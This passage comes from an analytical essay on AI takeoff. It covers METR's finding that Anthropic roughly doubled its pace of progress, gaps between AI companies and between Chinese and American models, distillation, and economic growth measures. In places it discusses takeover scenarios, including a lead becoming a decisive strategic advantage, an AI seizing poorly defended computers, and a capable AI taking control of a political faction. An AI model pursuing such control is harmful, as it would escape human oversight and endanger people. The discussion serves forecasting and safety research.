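The result barely depends on the elasticity σ, which measures how easily code can substitute for other work. When σ is low, code is of little use without other work, so researchers spend less time coding, and AI must have made coding extremely fast for total code output to rise eightfold. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller gain in code per hour is enough.

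| σ | Code per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 per cent | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 per cent | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95 per cent | 3.07 times |

If AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, the speed-up is between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa settled on about 2.5.

Kwa's formula is more reliable than the figure put into it. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier to the same extent, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agreed that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much over a single measure. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary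 and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code, for which Kwa's simplest formula gives a speed-up of only 1.6. A forum commenter on Kwa's note added that making code easier to produce lets people test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common.

Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, because experiments need compute. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

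### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The work required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the investigation. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations.

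METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in AECI since October 2025, which has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

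Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. But the unreleased models continued along the steeper line, which a single jump cannot explain. METR did not test these models itself. It relied on Anthropic's scores, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

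METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast if its pace has doubled, or about 1.3 times as fast if the true acceleration is only 1.4-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

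Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and said it redacted most of the key evidence because the evidence could help other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. METR controlled its own conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on the question that matters most for the takeoff debate. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

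Anthropic had reached a similar estimate privately. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

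### A late start on reinforcement learning

Anthropic may have started training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did, as nostalgebraist suspects, and that could explain the public part of this evidence. When OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, nobody thought coding agents were responsible, because they were not good enough yet. If AI had caused Anthropic's later doubling on top of that one, the industry's best score should now be rising at about four times its original rate, but it is rising at about twice the original rate.

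A late start would explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. It also fits the kind of progress METR measured, since reinforcement learning works best on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's year at a faster pace is also consistent with a late start, because OpenAI stayed on its new trend line for more than a year after 2024, at a time when AI could do little of the research.

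The faster fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well, because reinforcement learning cannot directly improve that loss. METR had access to data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each part of training, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It had already allowed for other causes in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's explanation applies best. Both accounts could be partly right, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI helping to keep it going. The public benchmark scores do not show how much each contributed, though METR's redacted evidence might.

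### One faster year or growing acceleration

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger gain in research labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is now at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI improves through both better software and more training compute. If each had contributed half of the progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in research, so AI would have to multiply research labour by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times.

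That would only be enough to start the acceleration. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra guesses that the necessary gain is now about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra means a gain as large as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. That is more impressive than each researcher having the output of a ten-person team, because people in a team have to coordinate.

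This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. On Cotra's assumptions, researchers working 2.5 times as fast would improve software about 1.6 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace by only 30 to 40 per cent. Kwa's figure is for the spring of 2026 and covers only coding, and AI has improved since then. But METR's trend starts in October 2025, so AI would also have had to help a great deal in the earlier months. Either Kwa's estimate was too low, or Cotra's model gives labour too little weight, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

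A single gain in productivity could double the rate of progress only temporarily. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5 in the research equation from the earlier models, and that AI makes everyone four times as productive. The rate of progress doubles at first. It falls to 1.4 times the old rate by the time software is twice as good as it would otherwise have been, and returns to the old rate once software is four times as good. AI has to keep adding more research labour to hold the doubled pace, and its contribution has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate further.

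One year of data cannot distinguish a steady faster pace from a growing acceleration. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year. A lasting doubling and an acceleration that doubled the pace every year would both add 30 points in the first year. Over the next two years, the lasting doubling would add 30 points each year, while the acceleration would add 60 and then 120. METR's 95 per cent interval for the new slope is 1.5 to 2.8, so METR could also easily miss a moderate increase within the year. Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect AI to speed up researchers more and more, and calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding growth would bring superintelligence within a year. But nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's public scores have so far looked roughly like a straight line since the slope changed.

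### What the finding says about the feedback loop

AI could soon do nearly all AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion, if each improvement did too little to speed up the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore separates evidence that full automation is near from evidence about what would follow. He took METR's report as a strong reason to expect automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to think an explosion more likely.

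Davidson breaks the software feedback loop into three stages. AI with a higher capability score provides more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort raises the capability score again.

He changed his mind most about how much labour a more capable AI provides. If METR is right, Anthropic gained an enormous amount of research labour from about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, far more than he had expected. But the gain per point of progress may still be too small for a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that such a loop would need about 15 per cent a point, and had got about 9 per cent from the older staff survey. AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, and even if AI multiplied research labour tenfold over those 29 points, the gain would be about 8 per cent a point. The earlier rate therefore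 seems to have held over more progress without clearly rising, though AECI and the public index may not match exactly, and the latest points may have added more labour than the first.

Davidson changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour helps without extra compute. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Compute also grew throughout the year, so the report does not show what would happen if it stopped growing, especially if many new methods work only at larger scales. METR saw no important bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

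For the last part of the loop, from research effort back to capability, Davidson looked at the share of the acceleration that AI did not cause. If Anthropic progressed faster in late 2025 without a matching increase in effort, each unit of effort must have achieved more than he had thought. The acceleration is therefore some evidence for a stronger loop even if AI provided little extra labour, unless Anthropic also sped up its hiring or its expansion of experiment compute. But if the extra productivity came from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, it may not last once Anthropic has made the easy gains.

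Davidson concluded that it "could still go either way", and was less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seemed to be. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep AI progress accelerating, he expects progress to become much faster once AI can do all of the research.

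## Does one project pull away from the rest?

The speed-up at Anthropic would matter most to the 2008 debate if the company's competitors could not match it. Much of that debate was about whether the gains would stay inside the project that made them. Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would hardly be able to share what they had learned. Hanson expected designs to converge, so that sharing would become easy and competing projects would improve together.

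In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what would decide whether one project pulls away from the rest. Hanson listed things that keep competitors close, including firms owning large shares in one another. Yudkowsky added that competitors with very different designs would be further apart, and that they would share less if they had different values and saw themselves as racing for a single prize.

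### What passes between AI projects

Designs did converge. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and nearly every leading language model since then has used some version of it.

Important methods have also spread quickly, even when their inventors tried to keep them secret. OpenAI released its first two reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it trained them. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and published its method. On Epoch AI's capability index, R1 scored 139.7, compared with about 136 for each of OpenAI's first two. Google and Anthropic had reasoning models by the end of February 2025. OpenAI had improved its own by then, so it was still ahead. But one of the biggest advances since the transformer had given it a head start of only a few months.

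People take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from several competitors at very high salaries. Meta's best score rose by almost 20 points between April 2025 and April 2026. The industry's best score rose more slowly, but Meta was still more than four months behind it.

It is much harder to transfer what a model has learned. If two networks each have one neuron that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs, but in the opposite order, averaging them neuron by neuron produces two neurons that respond weakly to both animals. Real networks have billions of connections, and separately trained ones arrange them differently. Averaging works much better for models that started as copies of the same trained network, such as one adapted for law and another for medicine. Researchers can also train a small component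 to connect a vision model to a language model. But companies usually train a new base model from scratch, even when they own the old one. Yudkowsky was mostly right that it would be hard to exchange learned content directly between unrelated AIs.

Distillation avoids this problem. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so the two networks don't need to share any internal structure. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* calls the model "somewhat distilled". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why it is so much weaker at breaking into computers than at other tasks.

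Distillation is closer to leakage than to the trade Hanson had in mind, because the leading companies do not want it. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique, but also reports a White House memorandum against it and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to counter it. A developer can only distil a model it has access to, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. Companies have also become more secretive about their own methods, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

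### The gaps between companies

By Epoch AI's scores, the lead has changed hands nine times since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic traded it until September 2024, when OpenAI regained it with its reasoning models. Google then led for about two weeks in spring 2025 and about three weeks that autumn, but OpenAI overtook it both times. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026. GPT-4 led for almost a year, but no company has since led for much more than seven months.

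The table gives each company's best released model in mid-August 2026. The last column divides each model's gap to the best score, in points, by the 14 points a year that the best score has been gaining.

| Company | Best model | ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
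| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points, so Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level. Google's score is for a model from its cheaper Flash line, so it may understate what the company could do.

All of them have released newer models since. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

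A few very large firms do most of the leading work, so the field resembles neither the small project Yudkowsky imagined nor the open economy Hanson did. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the front and a changing group of dozens in China. Newcomers can still catch up if they have enough money. xAI, founded in 2023, came within a point of the best score in July 2025. The firms are also entangled in ways Hanson anticipated in his list. For example, Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while competing with it.

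### Open models and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's computers. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average three months, or 7 points, behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 it put the gap at four months, or 8 points. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The gap in months can come out too low if it counts from the release of the first closed model that was at least as good as the open one, because that closed model may have been much better.

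The gap seems to be larger in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The overall gap has therefore widened slightly, while the computer security gap has probably narrowed.

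Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the gap between the United States and China overlaps with the gap between closed and open models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen, and that every model to take the overall lead had been American. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

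Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Fortune (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the best American model was 39 points ahead in March 2026, down from more than 300 in 2023, on Arena, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. If Arena scores work like chess ratings, people preferred the American model about 56 per cent of the time in March, compared with at least 85 per cent in 2023. But people may like two models' answers almost equally even if only one of the models could solve a much harder problem.

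Kimi K3 renewed the argument that summer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (The Decoder) added that it did far worse on very difficult mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models in computer security.

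*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on the measure. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, more than half of which consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier. On the ECI, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, it scored between two OpenAI models from February and March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. China would overtake the United States in late 2027 by the first measure, but not at all by the second.

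These figures measure the backward gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If a company is 6 points behind, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10, the backward gap is about five months and the forward gap is about seven. The same article estimated that Moonshot or its Chinese competitor Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 a higher score than the article had assumed, which would shorten that estimate somewhat.

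By late November, the outlook had changed again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls on chips and the crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. The gap has not steadily widened or narrowed.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

For an intelligence explosion, the important comparison is between companies' best internal models, which can do AI research before anyone else has access to them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and three and a half months before it released the similarly capable Claude Fable 5. The loss curve Anthropic published in December also included three unreleased models.

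Delays like these hide a larger gap only if the leader holds its models back longer than its competitors do. Suppose an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one five months after that release, following one month of internal use. The releases are five months apart, but the American company had its model eight months earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that something like this was happening in July, because OpenAI and Anthropic test their models more thoroughly and were holding back their strongest ones.

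The hidden gap between the American leaders is probably smaller. Outsiders estimate that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on the ECI. OpenAI released a model at that level two months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, and must have had it internally for some time before the release. But outsiders learn about internal models only when companies choose to disclose them, so a company could be further ahead today without anyone else knowing.

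### What a six-month lead is worth

Bostrom calls the outcome Yudkowsky feared a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one project to take control of the world. Whether a six-month lead could become decisive depends on how fast AI is improving and who benefits from the improvements.

At 14 points a year, a six-month lead equals 7 points, roughly the difference between the best released models of December 2025 and June 2026. A lead of that size is commercially valuable but nowhere near enough to dominate other countries. The table starts with a 7-point lead and shows what happens when progress becomes ten times as fast.

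| Who speeds up tenfold | Lead after one year | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's level of that day |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 points | 6 months |
| Both, on the same day | 7 points | 18 days |
| The leader first, then the rival when it reaches the same level | 70 points | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 133 points | 9.5 years |

Acceleration can therefore shrink a six-month lead to 18 days or greatly widen the gap in capability. The outcome in the second row is more likely if companies sell their best models as soon as they have them, because competitors can then use those models in their own research. The outcome in the third row is more likely if each company has to rely on its own models. The rival is then never more than six months behind, but those six months contain five years of progress at the present rate. The resulting gap of 70 points is larger than the gap of about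 50 between GPT-3.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Copying would reduce the lead, but perhaps not by enough. If followers still needed four months to copy an advance, the leader would be 47 points ahead by the time they finished. If AI also made copying ten times as fast, they would be less than 5 points behind. Mowshowitz similarly observes that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

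A large lead on an index might still not be decisive. The leader would have to use it to gain weapons, factories or control of other people's computers before its rivals caught up, and some of those rivals are countries with nuclear weapons. Weaker AI can also be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A rival half a year behind would therefore have some ability to retaliate, at least at today's pace of progress.

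A company with enough chips to run a million copies of its model is more powerful than one that can run only a hundred thousand copies of an equally good model, but benchmarks don't measure this difference. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs, so an early lead could also leave competitors without the computers they need to catch up.

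Outsiders might intervene first. Yudkowsky added to Hanson's list, among other things, authorities that limit how powerful any competitor can become. A very large company is easier to watch than a secret project in a basement, and it depends on suppliers, investors and a government that could all refuse to cooperate. But laws and court cases often take more than six months, which in the third row is enough time for the leader to get 70 points ahead.

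## What the economy shows

Economic statistics measure how much more people produce with AI, rather than what it can do on tests. They are also needed to judge whether a takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, meaning that world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

### The growth rates to look for

Output that grows by a fraction g each year takes ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years to double.

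| Growth per year | Time to double | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | roughly the current rate for the world |
| 4.3% | 16.5 years | the American rate in the third quarter of 2026 |
| 9% | 8 years | on Christiano's view, comes before a two-year doubling |
| 19% | 4 years | on Christiano's view, comes before a one-year doubling |
| 41% | 2 years | |
| 100% | 1 year | |

If Christiano is right, growth should stay in the middle of this table for years before it reaches the bottom. Output could double in four years with steady growth of 19 per cent a year, or with growth of 8, 14, 22 and 34 per cent in successive years. An early sign would be several years of world growth at 5 or 6 per cent.

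### Output and productivity in 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth to slow from 3.5 per cent in 2025 to 3.1 per cent in 2026, then rise to 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The war in Iran raised energy prices, and IMF economists think the AI boom offset some of the damage. AI may therefore be adding to growth even though overall growth has slowed.

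The American figures are stronger. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official release, puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, up from 2.2 per cent in the second quarter. Output rose by about 1.1 per cent in three months, a pace that would add up to 4.3 per cent over a year. One quarter is weak evidence of the trend. The annual rate was only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and the IMF expects growth of 2.3 per cent for 2026 as a whole.

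Much of the economy's recent strength comes from building AI rather than from using it to produce more. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision of growth, initially estimated at 3.4 per cent, to AI construction, software investment and consumer spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) describes the initial figures, in which business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent. Housing investment fell by 3.3 per cent, as data centres displaced home building.

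Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians count the $10 billion as investment and subtract the $6 billion as imports, so American output rises by $4 billion. It would rise by the same amount even if nobody ever used the building. Spending another $10 billion the following year would only keep output the same, so the company would have to spend more to add to growth again.

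Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better indicator of the effects of using AI. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, but at only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Productivity rose 2.1 per cent over the whole year, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the American average since the late 1940s, and at that rate productivity takes 33 years to double. Even this figure does not isolate AI's contribution, because productivity also rises when sales recover faster than companies hire.

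The IMF finds that AI can make particular tasks much more efficient but has had a limited effect on the economy as a whole, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报. In the IMF's optimistic scenario, companies build more AI than expected, productivity gains are larger and arrive sooner, and world output in 2029 is 0.6 per cent higher than in its main forecast. A four-year doubling would raise output by 100 per cent in roughly the same time.

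### Revenue and paid work

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. Todd prefers revenue to benchmarks as a measure because it is harder to game. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026. At that pace it would grow 81-fold in a year, which Todd thought unlikely because there was not enough compute to serve so many customers.

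Revenue growth seems to have slowed in the autumn, at least at OpenAI. In December, Fortune relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. If it had kept growing three- or fourfold a year, it would have risen by 20 to 26 per cent in that time. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly, and The Next Web reported that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. An earlier figure of $70 billion is not comparable with the $50 billion because, Axios reported, it counted sales through partners in full. Two flat months at one company may not last, but they are a reason not to project the spring's growth rate very far ahead.

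These sums are still small compared with the world economy. In October, Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, which is less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Customers may get far more value than they pay for, especially when competition keeps prices low, but even a value several times that revenue would be hard to see in the growth figures.

The price of compute might be an earlier warning sign. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips had been falling by about 30 per cent a year, then rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. A leading chip cost about $2 an hour to rent, far below an American office worker's wage of about $50 an hour. Todd thinks the price could approach that wage if AI could fully replace remote workers, because companies would bid for the chips to run it.

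The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that people have paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

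This is a large improvement in thirteen months, but it is too recent to have affected output in the third quarter, which ended in September. It also doesn't mean that AI could immediately take over 41 per cent of freelance work. A client still has to find out which projects the agent got wrong, and for some projects that may take nearly as long as doing the work. Freelance projects also tend to have clear instructions and a finished product to hand over, while many employees do work that is harder to separate from the rest of their company's work.

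### Why faster tasks add less to output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers under such an order might also split their work into smaller changes, and the number of changes does not measure the software's value to the firm's customers.

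Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads had not risen to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. A bottleneck could explain a gap of this size. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, including 36 hours of coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours become 13, but the other 64 hours of planning, reviewing and testing stay the same. The release then takes 77 hours, so the team can produce only 1.3 times as many. If the new releases are also less useful than the old ones, or customers have no time to try them, the benefit to the economy will be smaller still.

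Adoption also takes time, because companies have to reorganise before they can make full use of a new technology. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly restructuring, which may lower output at first. A company that spends a year rebuilding its procedures around AI agents records the costs that year but doesn't see the benefits in its accounts until later.

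The way economists calculate growth also limits the effect of a very large improvement in one industry. They weight each product by its share of spending, so free services hardly count, and a product that becomes very cheap usually loses weight. Suppose software makes up 10 per cent of spending, AI makes it ten times cheaper, and people respond by using three times as much. Software's share of spending then falls to 3 per cent, and a second round of the same changes adds less than a third as much to growth as the first. Rapid growth in total output therefore requires AI to improve many industries, including the ones where people spend most of their money.

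### The dispute over GDP as a measure

Kokotajlo objects to measuring AI takeoff by economic growth because he thinks what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come years before or after growth accelerates. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design new products, test them and build factories. But a single very capable AI might be able to take control of a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, as in a cold war.

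Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquests. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Christiano objected that growth was already unusual in some of the countries concerned. Britain's population grew by about 0.39 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and concluded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. His main argument doesn't depend on it, though, because the abilities that make AI dangerous need not arrive at the same time as those that make it profitable.

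Smooth progress in AI can also look sudden in the output figures. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year and AI adds its own output, which grows by the same factor every year. The table shows total output around the first time it doubles within one year.

| | AI output triples every year | AI output quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before it begins | 101 | 100 |
| Three years before | 104 | 101 |
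| Two years before | 111 | 103 |
| One year before | 133 | 113 |
| When it begins | 200 | 150 |
| When it ends | 400 | 300 |

If AI output triples every year, total output grows by 98 per cent in the four years before the one-year doubling, and a little ordinary growth in the rest of the economy would make that a four-year doubling. If AI output quadruples every year, total output grows by only half in those four years, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition even though AI's own growth rate never changes. In Todd's figures for 2025 and early 2026, revenue grew fast enough for a fast takeoff, but it would have to keep growing at that pace until AI rivalled the rest of the economy.

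Christiano accepted part of this argument. In a comment written when AI revenue was still in the billions, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50. But nearly all the cases he had in mind were close to the boundary between fast and slow, and his probability for a far more abrupt leap had fallen below 10 per cent. He thought that if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Current revenue is still in the tens or hundreds of billions.

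Christiano had several reasons for keeping the measure. People and AI can produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so output should start rising earlier than in the table. For example, AI might do tasks that take a few hours while people manage projects that take months. He guessed there was a 30 per cent chance that this effect alone would make takeoff clearly slow, but conceded that companies might gain so much from removing people altogether that the effect would be small. He also expected companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so they could use each generation widely before a much better one replaced it. He could easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars to the economy well before superintelligence, as long as it had until the 2030s.

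Another advantage of his definition is that anyone can check whether it has been met. Kokotajlo would instead ask whether, in the years before the point of no return, there are warnings, awareness of the risks, several competing powers, varied AI systems and visible upheaval. These are closer to what matters for safety, but people could easily disagree about whether they had happened.

Christiano had meant a fast takeoff to be unprecedented. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested whether it would be by looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases, both very old. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the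 beginning of farming, though it had never before doubled in as few as 24,000 years. The data for both periods are sparse, and the evidence for the farming case is the weaker of the two. AI Impacts also noted a month after publication that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. On its figures, the slower doubling came first in every later acceleration, including the industrial revolution. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual, but perhaps not unprecedented.

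### Ordinary growth and the two forecasts

World growth of about 3 per cent fits Yudkowsky's forecast that output would stay near its trend until an AI no longer needed the human economy. It fits Christiano's forecast equally well if transformative AI is still ten years away, and someone who expects no takeoff at all would also predict it. It is still largely too early to use growth figures to choose between these views.

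That will change if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. If the first one-year doubling of output begins in January 2030, a four-year doubling would have to finish by the end of 2029 to come first. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, so output would then have to grow by 37 per cent in both 2028 and 2029. Anyone who expects a one-year doubling to begin by 2030 should therefore already expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. But this would not by itself support Yudkowsky's idea of a sudden leap inside one project, because steady growth in AI across many companies could produce the same figures.

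Christiano expected computing and AI to make up 10 to 20 per cent of world output by the time AI takes over AI research. It may be possible to test this prediction sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for less than a thousandth of world output, although the computing industry as a whole is much larger. If AI takes over the research while computing and AI still make up far less than 10 per cent, Yudkowsky will have been right that weaker AI would have little effect on the economy before then.

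## The public bets and how they came out

It may be years before growth figures favor Christiano's view or Yudkowsky's, but people have bet on earlier events. The best-known bet is between the two men, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a contest for school students, who get four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days.

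### The olympiad bet

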